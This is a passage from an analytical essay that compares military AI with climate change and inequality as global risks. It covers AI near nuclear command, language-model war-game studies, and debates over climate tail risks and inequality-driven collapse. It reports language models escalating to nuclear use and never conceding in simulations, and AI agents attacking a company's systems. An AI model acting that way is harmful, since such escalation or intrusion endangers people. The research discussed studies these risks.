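AI in supporting systems is a less obvious danger. Nuclear forces depend on electricity grids, intelligence networks and the vehicles that carry warheads, and a failure in any of these could spread. Many systems also serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If one side used AI to disable a satellite to win a conventional battle, the other might think a nuclear attack had begun.

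AI makes convincing disinformation easier to produce, and a third party could use it to set two nuclear-armed rivals against each other. AI could also help hackers break into nuclear command systems, and the victim might not quickly learn who was responsible or what they wanted. When Maas and colleagues wrote, there was no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. AI agents have since attacked a company's systems in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but nuclear command networks are presumably much harder targets. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses, so its net effect on cybersecurity is uncertain.

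Finally, AI could upset the balance between nuclear forces. A state deters a nuclear attack partly by keeping weapons that would survive one, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI made these easier to find, the state might feel pressure to use them before losing them, and a rival might be tempted to strike first. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

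The one partial test of this fear came when Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Conventional attacks on nuclear forces therefore don't always lead to nuclear escalation, although these strikes left most of Russia's arsenal intact.

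### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' May 2026 report on AI and global security uses a formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is a useful way to sort the six routes. A state with better tools for finding submarines is a greater threat. Officers who trust their software too much are a vulnerability. If events move too fast for leaders to contain a limited strike, the consequences are worse.

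Because the formula multiplies these terms, modest increases in each can raise the risk substantially. If AI raised each by 10 per cent, the risk would rise by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). To limit the risk, the Federation recommends that high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear forces, have independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, funded the report and helped organise the workshops, though the Federation says the views are the authors' own. A larger problem is that nobody has measured how much AI changes any of the three terms.

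### War games with language models

Experiments with language models are the main source of quantitative evidence on AI and escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, run eight invented nations in a simulated conflict. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their behaviour. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

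*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The models led rival nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the side whose action had changed.

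Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

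The 95 per cent figure may count models that threatened a strategic attack without firing a weapon, because Payne's scale places that threat above tactical use. The game may also have encouraged escalation, since it had victory conditions and in at least one scenario a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. The players were all language models, so the results don't show whether people would have behaved differently in the same game.

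A larger experiment found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models to advise a state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the state and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

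The advice was also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The models recommended these nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of it may be appropriate.

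The two experiments' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns for each of two players. If each of those 32 decisions carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's models faced an opponent that could retaliate, while those in the other experiment answered one multiple-choice question and could not ask for more information or make a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

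These results are a good reason not to rely on a single answer from a language model in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence that AI will make nuclear war more likely, because no serious plan gives a chatbot command of a nuclear arsenal. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the decisions of officers who received a model's advice with those of officers who did not, which would be a more useful experiment.

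### Could AI reduce the danger?

AI might instead make nuclear war less likely. Software could compare signals from many satellites and radars, catch an error that a tired officer would miss, or detect a real attack earlier and give leaders more time. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among the benefits of AI, but it also lists new vulnerabilities and uncertainty that could make escalation more likely.

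Whether a more accurate warning system reduces the risk of nuclear war depends on how people respond to it. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false alarms a year, and officers fail to catch one in 1,000. A new AI system produces only two a year, but officers have come to trust it and fail to catch one in 100. The expected number of uncaught false alarms would then double, from one per century to two.

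- Old system: 10 × 1/1,000 = 1 uncaught false alarm per 100 years
- AI system: 2 × 1/100 = 2 uncaught false alarms per 100 years

The AI system produces one-fifth as many false alarms, but the danger doubles because officers become less careful. If they had remained as careful as before, the danger would have fallen by 80 per cent. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference.

The best-known false alarm supports arguments both for and against using AI in nuclear warning systems. When a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American missile attack in 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report it. SIPRI cites the case to show the value of human judgement. Better software might have prevented the false alarm, but an officer with a much more reliable system might also have less reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

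Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine as having said so in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. SIPRI's 2025 study of escalation gives a lower count of "just over half", based on explicit statements. These promises mainly address the first of the six routes, automated launch. They do not prevent AI from shaping the warnings and options that reach a leader.

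SIPRI points out that states have also not agreed on what human control means. A president who had five minutes to approve a launch, based on a warning that nobody could check, would still have made the final decision. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise any nuclear use at critical points beforehand. This would be a bigger change for France, Russia and the United States, where the leader alone can decide on a nuclear strike, than for China, which may already require the approval of a group.

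### From first use to a large exchange

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of how often one nuclear strike leads to many. When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, Japan had no nuclear weapons.

The weapons for a large nuclear exchange exist. NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* reports 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025. During the Cold War, the United States planned for nuclear war on an enormous scale. According to Maas and colleagues, planners in 1955 expected to kill 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The plan for 1962 would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide.

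How quickly a war could escalate depends on how ready states keep their weapons. Russia and the United States, which both have launch-on-warning policies, can fire some missiles within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake. Russia and the United States also have by far the largest arsenals, so they are among the states where a false alarm could do the most damage.

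On the other hand, the first explosion might frighten leaders into stopping. In Payne's simulation, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, but the models usually stopped short of all-out war. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If so, his results are a poor guide to what people would do after a real nuclear strike.

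### How bad a large exchange would be

A large nuclear exchange would easily meet the looser definitions of a global catastrophe. One modern weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so strikes on a few large cities in different regions could pass the threshold of one million deaths that Maas and colleagues use.

The threshold of a tenth of humanity is harder to reach through explosions and fallout alone. The 600 million deaths that Ellsberg described would have been almost a fifth of the world's population in the early 1960s but would be about 7 per cent today. Arsenals have also shrunk greatly since the Cold War. A nuclear war today would probably have to cause a famine to kill 830 million people.

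According to the theory of nuclear winter, which the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues made famous in 1983, burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years, and harvests would fail even in countries far from the war. The climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argue that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could cripple world agriculture.

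In the most widely cited recent estimates, Lili Xia and colleagues found in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures assume that international food trade would stop. Fewer people would starve if countries kept trading, or fed people the grain they now give to livestock.

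Other scientists think the climate effects would be much milder. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled a regional war with 100 relatively small bombs and concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Scientists mainly disagree about how much of a city would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. The US National Academies reviewed the research for Congress in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the effects on food supplies. The severity of the climate effects makes little difference to whether a war would kill one million people, but it could determine whether the war would kill a tenth of humanity.

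Extinction is a much stricter criterion. Even 5 billion deaths would leave more than 3 billion people alive. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, including through nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction from AI in general, but thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors because people are so numerous and widely spread.

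Some analyses that Maas and colleagues cite suggest that humanity could survive the loss of more than 99.99 per cent of its population, which would leave at most about 830,000 people. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out or rebuild a society with much worse prospects. Either outcome could count as an existential catastrophe.

### How much risk could AI add?

An example with invented figures shows how the premises combine. If the chance of a large nuclear exchange is 0.5 per cent each year and AI raises it by a fifth, it becomes 0.6 per cent.

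- Without AI: 1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup> = 4.9 per cent over ten years
- With AI: 1 − 0.994<sup>10</sup> = 5.8 per cent over ten years

AI adds about one percentage point to the probability of a large nuclear exchange over the decade. If the exchange killed 900 million people, as in the hypothetical nuclear war used earlier to compare definitions, that would mean about 8.6 million extra expected deaths. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

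| Yearly chance without AI | Effect of AI on that chance | Added chance over ten years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | Raises it by a fifth | 0.95 |
| 0.1 per cent | Raises it by a fifth | 0.2 |
| 1 per cent | Raises it by a fifth | 1.8 |
| 0.5 per cent | Raises it by a twentieth | 0.24 |
| 0.5 per cent | Doubles it | 4.7 |
| 0.5 per cent | Lowers it by a tenth | −0.48 |

The effect of AI matters most because it determines whether military AI adds any risk, but the evidence on it is weaker than the evidence on the yearly chance of war. Researchers can roughly estimate the yearly chance from past close calls and expert judgement. They have no comparable record of crises that AI made better or worse, and secrecy would hide many of the relevant cases.

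The example also assumes that the additional cases of nuclear use would be as likely to escalate as any others. Suppose the 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a large exchange comes from a 1 per cent chance of any nuclear use and a 50 per cent chance that it escalates that far. AI raises the chance of nuclear use to 1.2 per cent, but the additional cases are mostly isolated accidents, and only a quarter of them escalate. The yearly chance of a large exchange then rises to 0.55 per cent rather than 0.6, and AI adds about half a percentage point over ten years. If the additional cases were mostly false alarms in states that launch on warning, AI could add more than in the original example.

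Estimating existential risk also requires an estimate of the chance that humanity would never recover from a large nuclear exchange, and the evidence for that is even weaker. If Turchin and Denkenberger's figure of 10 per cent for a collapse of civilisation applied to every large exchange, AI would add an existential risk of roughly 1 in 1,000 over the decade. If the chance of never recovering were 0.1 per cent, AI would add about 1 in 100,000. Someone who expects the survivors to rebuild can therefore consistently rank military AI high among global catastrophic risks and low among existential ones.

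## Climate change and inequality under the same criteria

People most often compare military AI with climate change and inequality, which both already do a great deal of harm every year. A fair comparison uses the same criteria for all three, rather than ranking climate change and inequality by present damage and military AI by what might happen one day. The criteria are how severe the harm could be, whether humanity could recover from it, how likely it is, and when it would come. They also include whether the threat does the damage itself or makes other disasters more likely, and how good the evidence is.

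### Likely warming and extreme warming

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. It was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and 2025 was only slightly cooler. The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal concerns averages over decades, so the world has not yet missed it. In its 2025 report on emissions, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their pledges.

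Even central estimates of the effects of climate change imply serious harm. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. That would be 5 million deaths over 20 years, which is far less than a tenth of humanity.

Warming could also turn out much worse than the central estimate, even if emissions do not. One reason is uncertainty about climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, cite a best estimate of 3°C from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

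Eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log<sub>2</sub>(carbon dioxide concentration ÷ 280)

The figure of 280 parts per million is the concentration before industrialisation. If the concentration settled at 500 parts per million, the results would be:

- Sensitivity of 2.5°C: 2.1°C of warming
- Sensitivity of 3°C: 2.5°C of warming
- Sensitivity of 4.5°C: 3.8°C of warming

Very high climate sensitivities are also more probable than very low ones. Kemp and colleagues give an 18 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. That looks high, because the IPCC's likely range leaves at most about a third of the probability outside it, and an even split would put only 17 per cent above 4°C. But a smaller chance of extreme warming could still account for most of the expected harm. If there were a 95 per cent chance that warming kills 5 million people and a 5 per cent chance that it kills 500 million,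 the less likely outcome would account for about 84 per cent of the expected deaths.

- Likely outcome: 0.95 × 5 million = 4.75 million expected deaths
- Extreme outcome: 0.05 × 500 million = 25 million expected deaths

In this invented case, the extreme outcome accounts for 84 per cent of expected deaths, although it will probably never happen.

Tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, are another reason for concern. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by researchers at the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point, which has a central estimate of 1.2°C of warming. A collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards would matter far more for the food supply. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) reports that if these currents collapsed and the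 world also warmed by 2.5°C, more than half the land suitable for wheat and maize could be lost. It also cites an estimate of a 45 per cent chance of a collapse in "key ocean current circulations", possibly as early as 2040. In 2021, however, the IPCC had medium confidence that the main Atlantic circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Either experts disagree widely or the two statements concern different currents, so a ranking that used only one of them would be misleading.

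### The "Climate Endgame" debate

Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They found few quantitative estimates of the overall damage from warming of 3°C or more, and suggested that the Paris targets and scientists' habit of caution had focused research on milder scenarios.

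The paper defines three levels of severity:

- **Global decimation:** at least 10 per cent of people die, now about 830 million, and critical systems such as food supply suffer severe disruption, within years or decades.
- **Global catastrophe:** 25 per cent die, now about 2.1 billion, with the same disruption.
- **Human extinction:** nobody survives.

Kemp and colleagues call the percentages partly arbitrary. They intended 10 per cent to mark a loss with some historical precedent and 25 per cent to mark a loss without one. On this scale, the hypothetical nuclear war with 900 million deaths would be a decimation but not a catastrophe. They avoid the usual definition of existential risk because it requires agreement about humanity's long-term values, which isn't necessary for studying how people might die.

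They propose four questions for research:

- Could climate change cause mass extinctions?
- How could it cause death and illness on a huge scale?
- How vulnerable are societies to chains of crises that it sets off, such as conflict, political instability and financial collapse?
- How can researchers combine these findings with evidence on other global dangers in a single assessment?

The third question matters most for a comparison with military AI because it covers climate change as a risk factor as well as a direct cause. For example, drought might worsen a dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Kemp and colleagues raise the possibility of "warm wars", in which great powers use advanced technology to fight over the effects of climate change or attempts to control it, but they acknowledge that the link between climate and conflict is complicated.

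They report that the four largest maize exporters supply 87 per cent of world exports. The chance that all four lose more than 10 per cent of their crop in the same year rises from 7 per cent with 2°C of warming to 86 per cent with 4°C. They also project that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. This projection is weaker evidence than the maize figures because it assumes medium-high emissions and rapid population growth.

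Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie objected to that emissions scenario two months later in a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They considered it implausible that the world in 2100 would rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy, as the scenario assumes. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that the field had neglected them, noting that an even more extreme scenario made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts.

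Burgess and colleagues think a plausible high-emissions future would bring 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and reduce world economic output that year by roughly 2 to 15 per cent. Average incomes would still more than double in most countries, even in a pessimistic economic scenario. They also worry that exaggerated fears can lead governments to adopt harmful policies, as when forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

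Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe, because a study can assume high emissions and never consider famine or war. Moderate emissions might also produce extreme warming if the climate is very sensitive, and moderate warming might be disastrous for a fragile society. They divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer independently had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>).

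This calculation shows how small risks can add up, but it is not an estimate of the danger. The 99 per cent is an assumption, and at 99.9 per cent the result would be 0.5 per cent. It also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but high emissions alone would not do so if the climate responded weakly or societies coped. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, and they failed independently, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion. The real chance is presumably far from both extremes, because a failure in one layer makes others more likely, and nobody has measured by how much.

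Much of the remaining disagreement was about presentation. Climate Matters' *Climate Endgame*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog, describes the call for more research as largely uncontroversial among climate scientists. It criticises Kemp and his co-authors for their warlike language and for claiming that attention to extinction could spur action, a claim that revived an old dispute about whether fear motivates people. In Borenstein (2022), *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather supports studying catastrophic scenarios as long as nobody confuses the worst case with the most likely one. Kim Cobb, another climate scientist, doubts that talk of extinction works, because people tend to dismiss it as doom-mongering.

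### Planetary Solvency

Actuaries estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, and usually pay more attention to ruin than to the average year. *Planetary Solvency*, from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, applies this approach to climate change and the loss of nature, and sets out five levels of impact.

| Rating | Deaths | Loss of GDP | Warming by 2050 |
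|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | At least 1 per cent of people, over 80 million | At least 1 per cent | Below 1.5°C, with limited overshoot |
| Severe | At least 5 per cent, over 400 million | At least 5 per cent | 1.5°C, after an overshoot |
| Decimation | At least 10 per cent, over 800 million | At least 10 per cent | Up to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | At least 25 per cent, over 2 billion | At least 25 per cent | 2°C or more |
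| Extreme | At least 50 per cent, over 4 billion | At least 50 per cent | 3°C or more |

Trust and colleagues warn against reading along a row of their table and concluding that 2°C of warming by 2050 would kill 2 billion people. They describe the table as a way of ranking possible impacts rather than a prediction, and they explain that catastrophic warming need not immediately cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Their main dashboard gives no rating for deaths because there is too little research to support one. The deaths column therefore defines levels of severity but does not estimate how likely each one is.

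The labels are also odd. "Limited" starts at 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Trust and colleagues describe present-day mortality as limited, although they do not claim that climate change has killed anywhere near that many people.

They are more definite about temperature, rating warming above 2°C by 2050 as "highly likely", which they define as a probability of at least 90 per cent. But they put warming in 2024 at around 1.3°C and the recent rate at 0.26°C a decade. At that rate, warming would reach just under 2°C in 2050 (1.3 + 2.6 × 0.26 = 1.98). Their rating therefore depends on warming speeding up. It may well do so, but they say nobody yet knows whether the recent acceleration is permanent.

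Their economic figures are also open to dispute. They cite a forecast of a 19 per cent loss of GDP by 2050, which matches a paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues. *Nature* retracted that paper in December 2025, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Kotz and colleagues' corrected version put the loss at 17 per cent, a small change, but the episode showed how sensitive such models can be to data from a single country. IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* summary says that the economy could lose 50 per cent of GDP between 2070 and 2090, more than three times the highest loss that Burgess and colleagues cite for 2100. Trust and colleagues reasonably object that conventional models often leave out tipping points. This omission suggests that the conventional figures are too low, but it does not show that 50 per cent is right.

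The best part of the actuaries' case is about how much risk a government should accept. Bettis, Dietz and Silver had already compared climate policy with insurance regulation in *The risk of climate ruin* (2016). Regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to make ruin very unlikely. Trust and colleagues put the accepted risk of an insurer failing at 1 in 200 a year, whereas many carbon budgets give only an even chance of meeting a temperature target. The comparison is a little unfair, because missing a target is not the same as ruin. Still, a government could adopt the principle without accepting any of the disputed forecasts. It would choose the worst outcome it would tolerate, then decide how unlikely that outcome should be.

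### Could climate change end humanity?

Most people who study extreme risks think climate change could be a global catastrophe but is unlikely to cause extinction. Ord's estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe is typical. Even Kemp told Borenstein that anything close to extinction in the next century was "highly unlikely", because people are so resilient. He added that a 1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe would still be far too high.

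The main reason for expecting survival is that people live in very different climates and would not all suffer equally. Heat that made parts of South Asia or the Persian Gulf uninhabitable would leave large areas further from the equator where people could farm. Warming also takes decades, so people would have time to move, change crops or build shelter. Even the actuaries' "extreme" level, at which half of humanity dies, would leave about 4 billion people alive.

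The writer Mark Lynas, whose book on climate impacts Kemp and colleagues discuss, concludes that 6°C of warming would endanger humanity's survival. Climate change played a part in all five of the largest mass extinctions, which gives his conclusion some support. But the animals that died out could not store food or move crops, so these extinctions are better evidence of the danger to other species than to people.

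Permanent collapse is a more plausible route to an existential catastrophe. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Borenstein that he did not expect civilisation as we know it to outlast this century, although he thought resilient humans would survive. If their descendants rebuilt, the collapse would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. Large-scale farming societies arose only after the climate became unusually stable about 12,000 years ago, so a hotter and less stable climate might make rebuilding harder. But survivors would have domesticated crops and some written knowledge, which the first farmers lacked.

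Kemp and colleagues also describe "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. A warmer climate might be manageable in peacetime but prevent recovery from a nuclear war. On Turchin and Denkenberger's figures, the existential risk from nuclear war is about 1 per cent this century, assuming a 10 per cent chance that humanity never recovers from a collapse of civilisation. If warming raised that chance to 15 per cent, the existential risk would rise to 1.5 per cent.

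In this example, warming adds half a percentage point of existential risk without starting the war or killing everyone by itself. Military AI could make the war more likely and climate change could make recovery harder, so asking which one was responsible for the whole result would make little sense.

Climate change can permanently damage the planet without permanently destroying humanity's future. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming triggers the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Cities would have to retreat from rising seas over centuries, at enormous cost, but humanity could still have most of its future ahead of it.

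The word "existential" adds to the confusion because people use it for different things. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to threats to the survival or basic needs of a person, community or country, as well as of humanity. By that definition, sea-level rise is existential for a low-lying island state such as Tuvalu. A diplomat from Tuvalu and a philosopher who studies extinction could therefore agree on the facts about climate change and still disagree about whether to call it an existential risk.

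### Deaths from poverty that never become an event

Inequality is harder to assess because people who rank it as a global threat may mean that it does great harm now, that it makes societies more likely to collapse, or that it leaves people less able to cope with other disasters. Good evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

In 2025, a committee of independent experts led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz reported on global inequality to the G20, a forum of large economies. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had commissioned the report during his country's G20 presidency. The committee found that the richest 1 per cent of people received 41 per cent of all new wealth between 2000 and 2024, while the poorest half received 1 per cent. It called this an emergency and recommended an international panel on inequality, modelled on the IPCC.

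Child mortality gives a better idea than wealth figures of how many deaths are linked to inequality. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, or about 37 for every 1,000 births. In high-income countries, the rate is about 5 per 1,000. If every country had that rate, about 650,000 would have died.

- Deaths at the high-income rate: 4.8 million × 5/37 = 0.65 million
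- Additional deaths: 4.8 million − 0.65 million = 4.15 million a year

At this rate, the additional deaths reach one million about every three months and 10 million in two and a half years. Maas and colleagues use one million deaths as the threshold for a global catastrophe. The deaths also occur across several regions, so they meet the conditions on number, time and place.

Deaths from poverty still do not count as a global catastrophe, because Maas and colleagues require an event or a series of directly connected events. A child who dies of malaria in Nigeria and one who dies of pneumonia in Pakistan may both be victims of poverty, but neither death led to the other. There is no trigger or moment when an emergency begins. Analysts also usually measure a disaster by its excess deaths, those above the number in a normal year. The normal number already includes deaths from poverty, so this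 method excludes them.

This is reasonable for finding new dangers that existing institutions might miss, but it is a poor way to decide how much suffering matters. In expected deaths, a steady toll of 4 million a year is roughly equal to a 1 in 200 yearly chance of an event that kills 830 million people.

The calculation measures the effect of poverty and weak health care more than that of inequality itself, since a country could be equal and desperately poor. Inequality between countries is still relevant, because other countries have the money and medicine to prevent most of these deaths. The toll has fallen a great deal, from nearly 13 million child deaths in 1990. This decline is evidence against treating the harm as permanent for humanity as a whole, although it is permanent for each child who dies.

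### Does inequality make societies collapse?

The best-known model of the second claim is HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted it from equations that biologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people in the role of the wolves and natural resources in the role of the rabbits. They divided people into commoners, who do all the productive work, and elites, who do none. Four equations track how each quantity changes over time:

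- **Commoners:** births − deaths
- **Elites:** births − deaths
- **Nature:** regrowth − the amount that commoners extract
- **Wealth:** the amount that commoners extract − consumption by both groups

Each commoner receives a subsistence income, and each member of the elite receives κ times as much. When wealth falls below a threshold, payments shrink and commoners begin to starve. Elites can live on a much smaller share of their usual income, so they start to starve only when wealth falls to 1/κ of the threshold, or 1 per cent of it if κ is 100.

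In one simulation, Motesharrei and colleagues started with 100 commoners, an elite population of 0.001 and an inequality factor (κ) of 100. People used nature at the best sustainable rate, and for about 500 years the society looked like an equal one. Then the elite grew large enough to consume the accumulated wealth. The commoners starved, nobody was left to work, and the elite died out too, while nature recovered. In other simulations, perfectly equal societies collapsed because they used up their resources too fast. Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that either inequality or overuse can destroy a society by itself.

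The first result follows largely from what they assumed. A stable, unequal society in the model has to meet this condition:

Famine death rate − elite birth rate = κ × (famine death rate − commoner birth rate)

The standard settings give both groups a birth rate of 3 per cent and a famine death rate of 7 per cent. The left side is then 4 per cent and the right side is κ times 4 per cent, so they are equal only if κ is 1. Any lasting inequality prevents a stable balance, because elites always die less often in hard times and their children never become workers. To stabilise a society with κ at 10, Motesharrei and colleagues had to change the birth rates to 6.5 per cent for commoners and 2 per cent for elites. Real elites don't grow without limit, since many of their descendants lose their money and have to work.

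The paper acknowledges much of this. It calls the simulations "thought experiments" that do not describe particular societies, and it outlines plans for later versions in which inequality changes over time. It also assumes that the effects of new technology cancel out. Even so, it offers the decline of the Maya as an example of collapse through inequality, although many archaeologists also blame severe droughts, which the model leaves out. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose research on collapse the paper cites, told the journalist Keith Kloor that he considered it deeply flawed. Some news reports presented the paper as a NASA study, but according to MAHB, a network of scholars based at Stanford, the researchers used only a minor NASA grant to create the model and conducted the study independently.

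Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) relies on history instead of simulation, drawing on more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a hierarchy in which some people dominate others, often by controlling stored grain, weapons or land that people cannot easily leave. He argues that as elites take more, they fight among themselves, corruption spreads, and ordinary people become poorer and less healthy. The society may then fall to a drought, an epidemic or an invasion that it would once have survived.

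This account is more realistic than HANDY because inequality weakens a society and something else usually destroys it. In the terms used earlier, inequality is a risk factor. Showing that inequality caused the weakness is still hard. Nearly all large states in history were very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries, so finding inequality before a collapse is weak evidence that inequality contributed to it. A proper test would compare equally large and wealthy societies with different levels of inequality, but the records needed are often missing. Causation can also run the other way, since defeat or economic decline may let powerful families seize what remains.

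Modern evidence is better but concerns milder outcomes than collapse. The G20 committee reported that highly unequal countries are seven times as likely as more equal ones to suffer a decline in democracy. Weak institutions could cause both the inequality and the decline.

Past collapses were also not existential. Kemp argues that ordinary people sometimes became healthier after an empire fell, because they no longer had to support it. He expects a global collapse today to be far worse, since most people depend on distant suppliers for food and some governments have nuclear weapons. If he is right, inequality could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but its severity would come largely from nuclear weapons and dependence on distant food suppliers.

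### Inequality in other disasters

The third claim, that inequality worsens the response to other disasters, has stronger evidence, at least for inequality between countries. Rich countries bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if every country had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination. This estimate comes from a model, but the mechanism is simple, since the vaccines existed and went to other people first.

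The effect of inequality within a country is less clear. In early 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people, while a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed around 500. Chile was then one of the most unequal of the world's richer countries, but it had strict building rules and the money to follow them. The Haitian earthquake also struck much closer to a crowded capital. Poverty and poor construction explain the difference in deaths better than inequality within either country.

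Another possible mechanism in HANDY does not depend on the model's unrealistic birth rates. Wealth protects elites from the early effects of a crisis, so the people with the most power may be the last to see a reason to act. This could plausibly explain delay on climate change, since many of the people who decide on emissions can afford air conditioning and can move away from floods. But public opposition to higher energy prices can also slow climate policy, and much of it comes from people who are not rich.

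### The three threats compared

In the table, "disputed" means that informed people disagree substantially about the answer. The entries for military AI draw on the earlier findings about drone swarms and nuclear war.

| Test | Military AI | Climate change | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A million deaths from autonomous weapons alone would be hard to achieve; a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions or billions (disputed) | Millions of deaths from likely warming; possibly hundreds of millions or more in extreme cases (disputed) | About 4 million additional child deaths a year, linked to poverty as much as to inequality |
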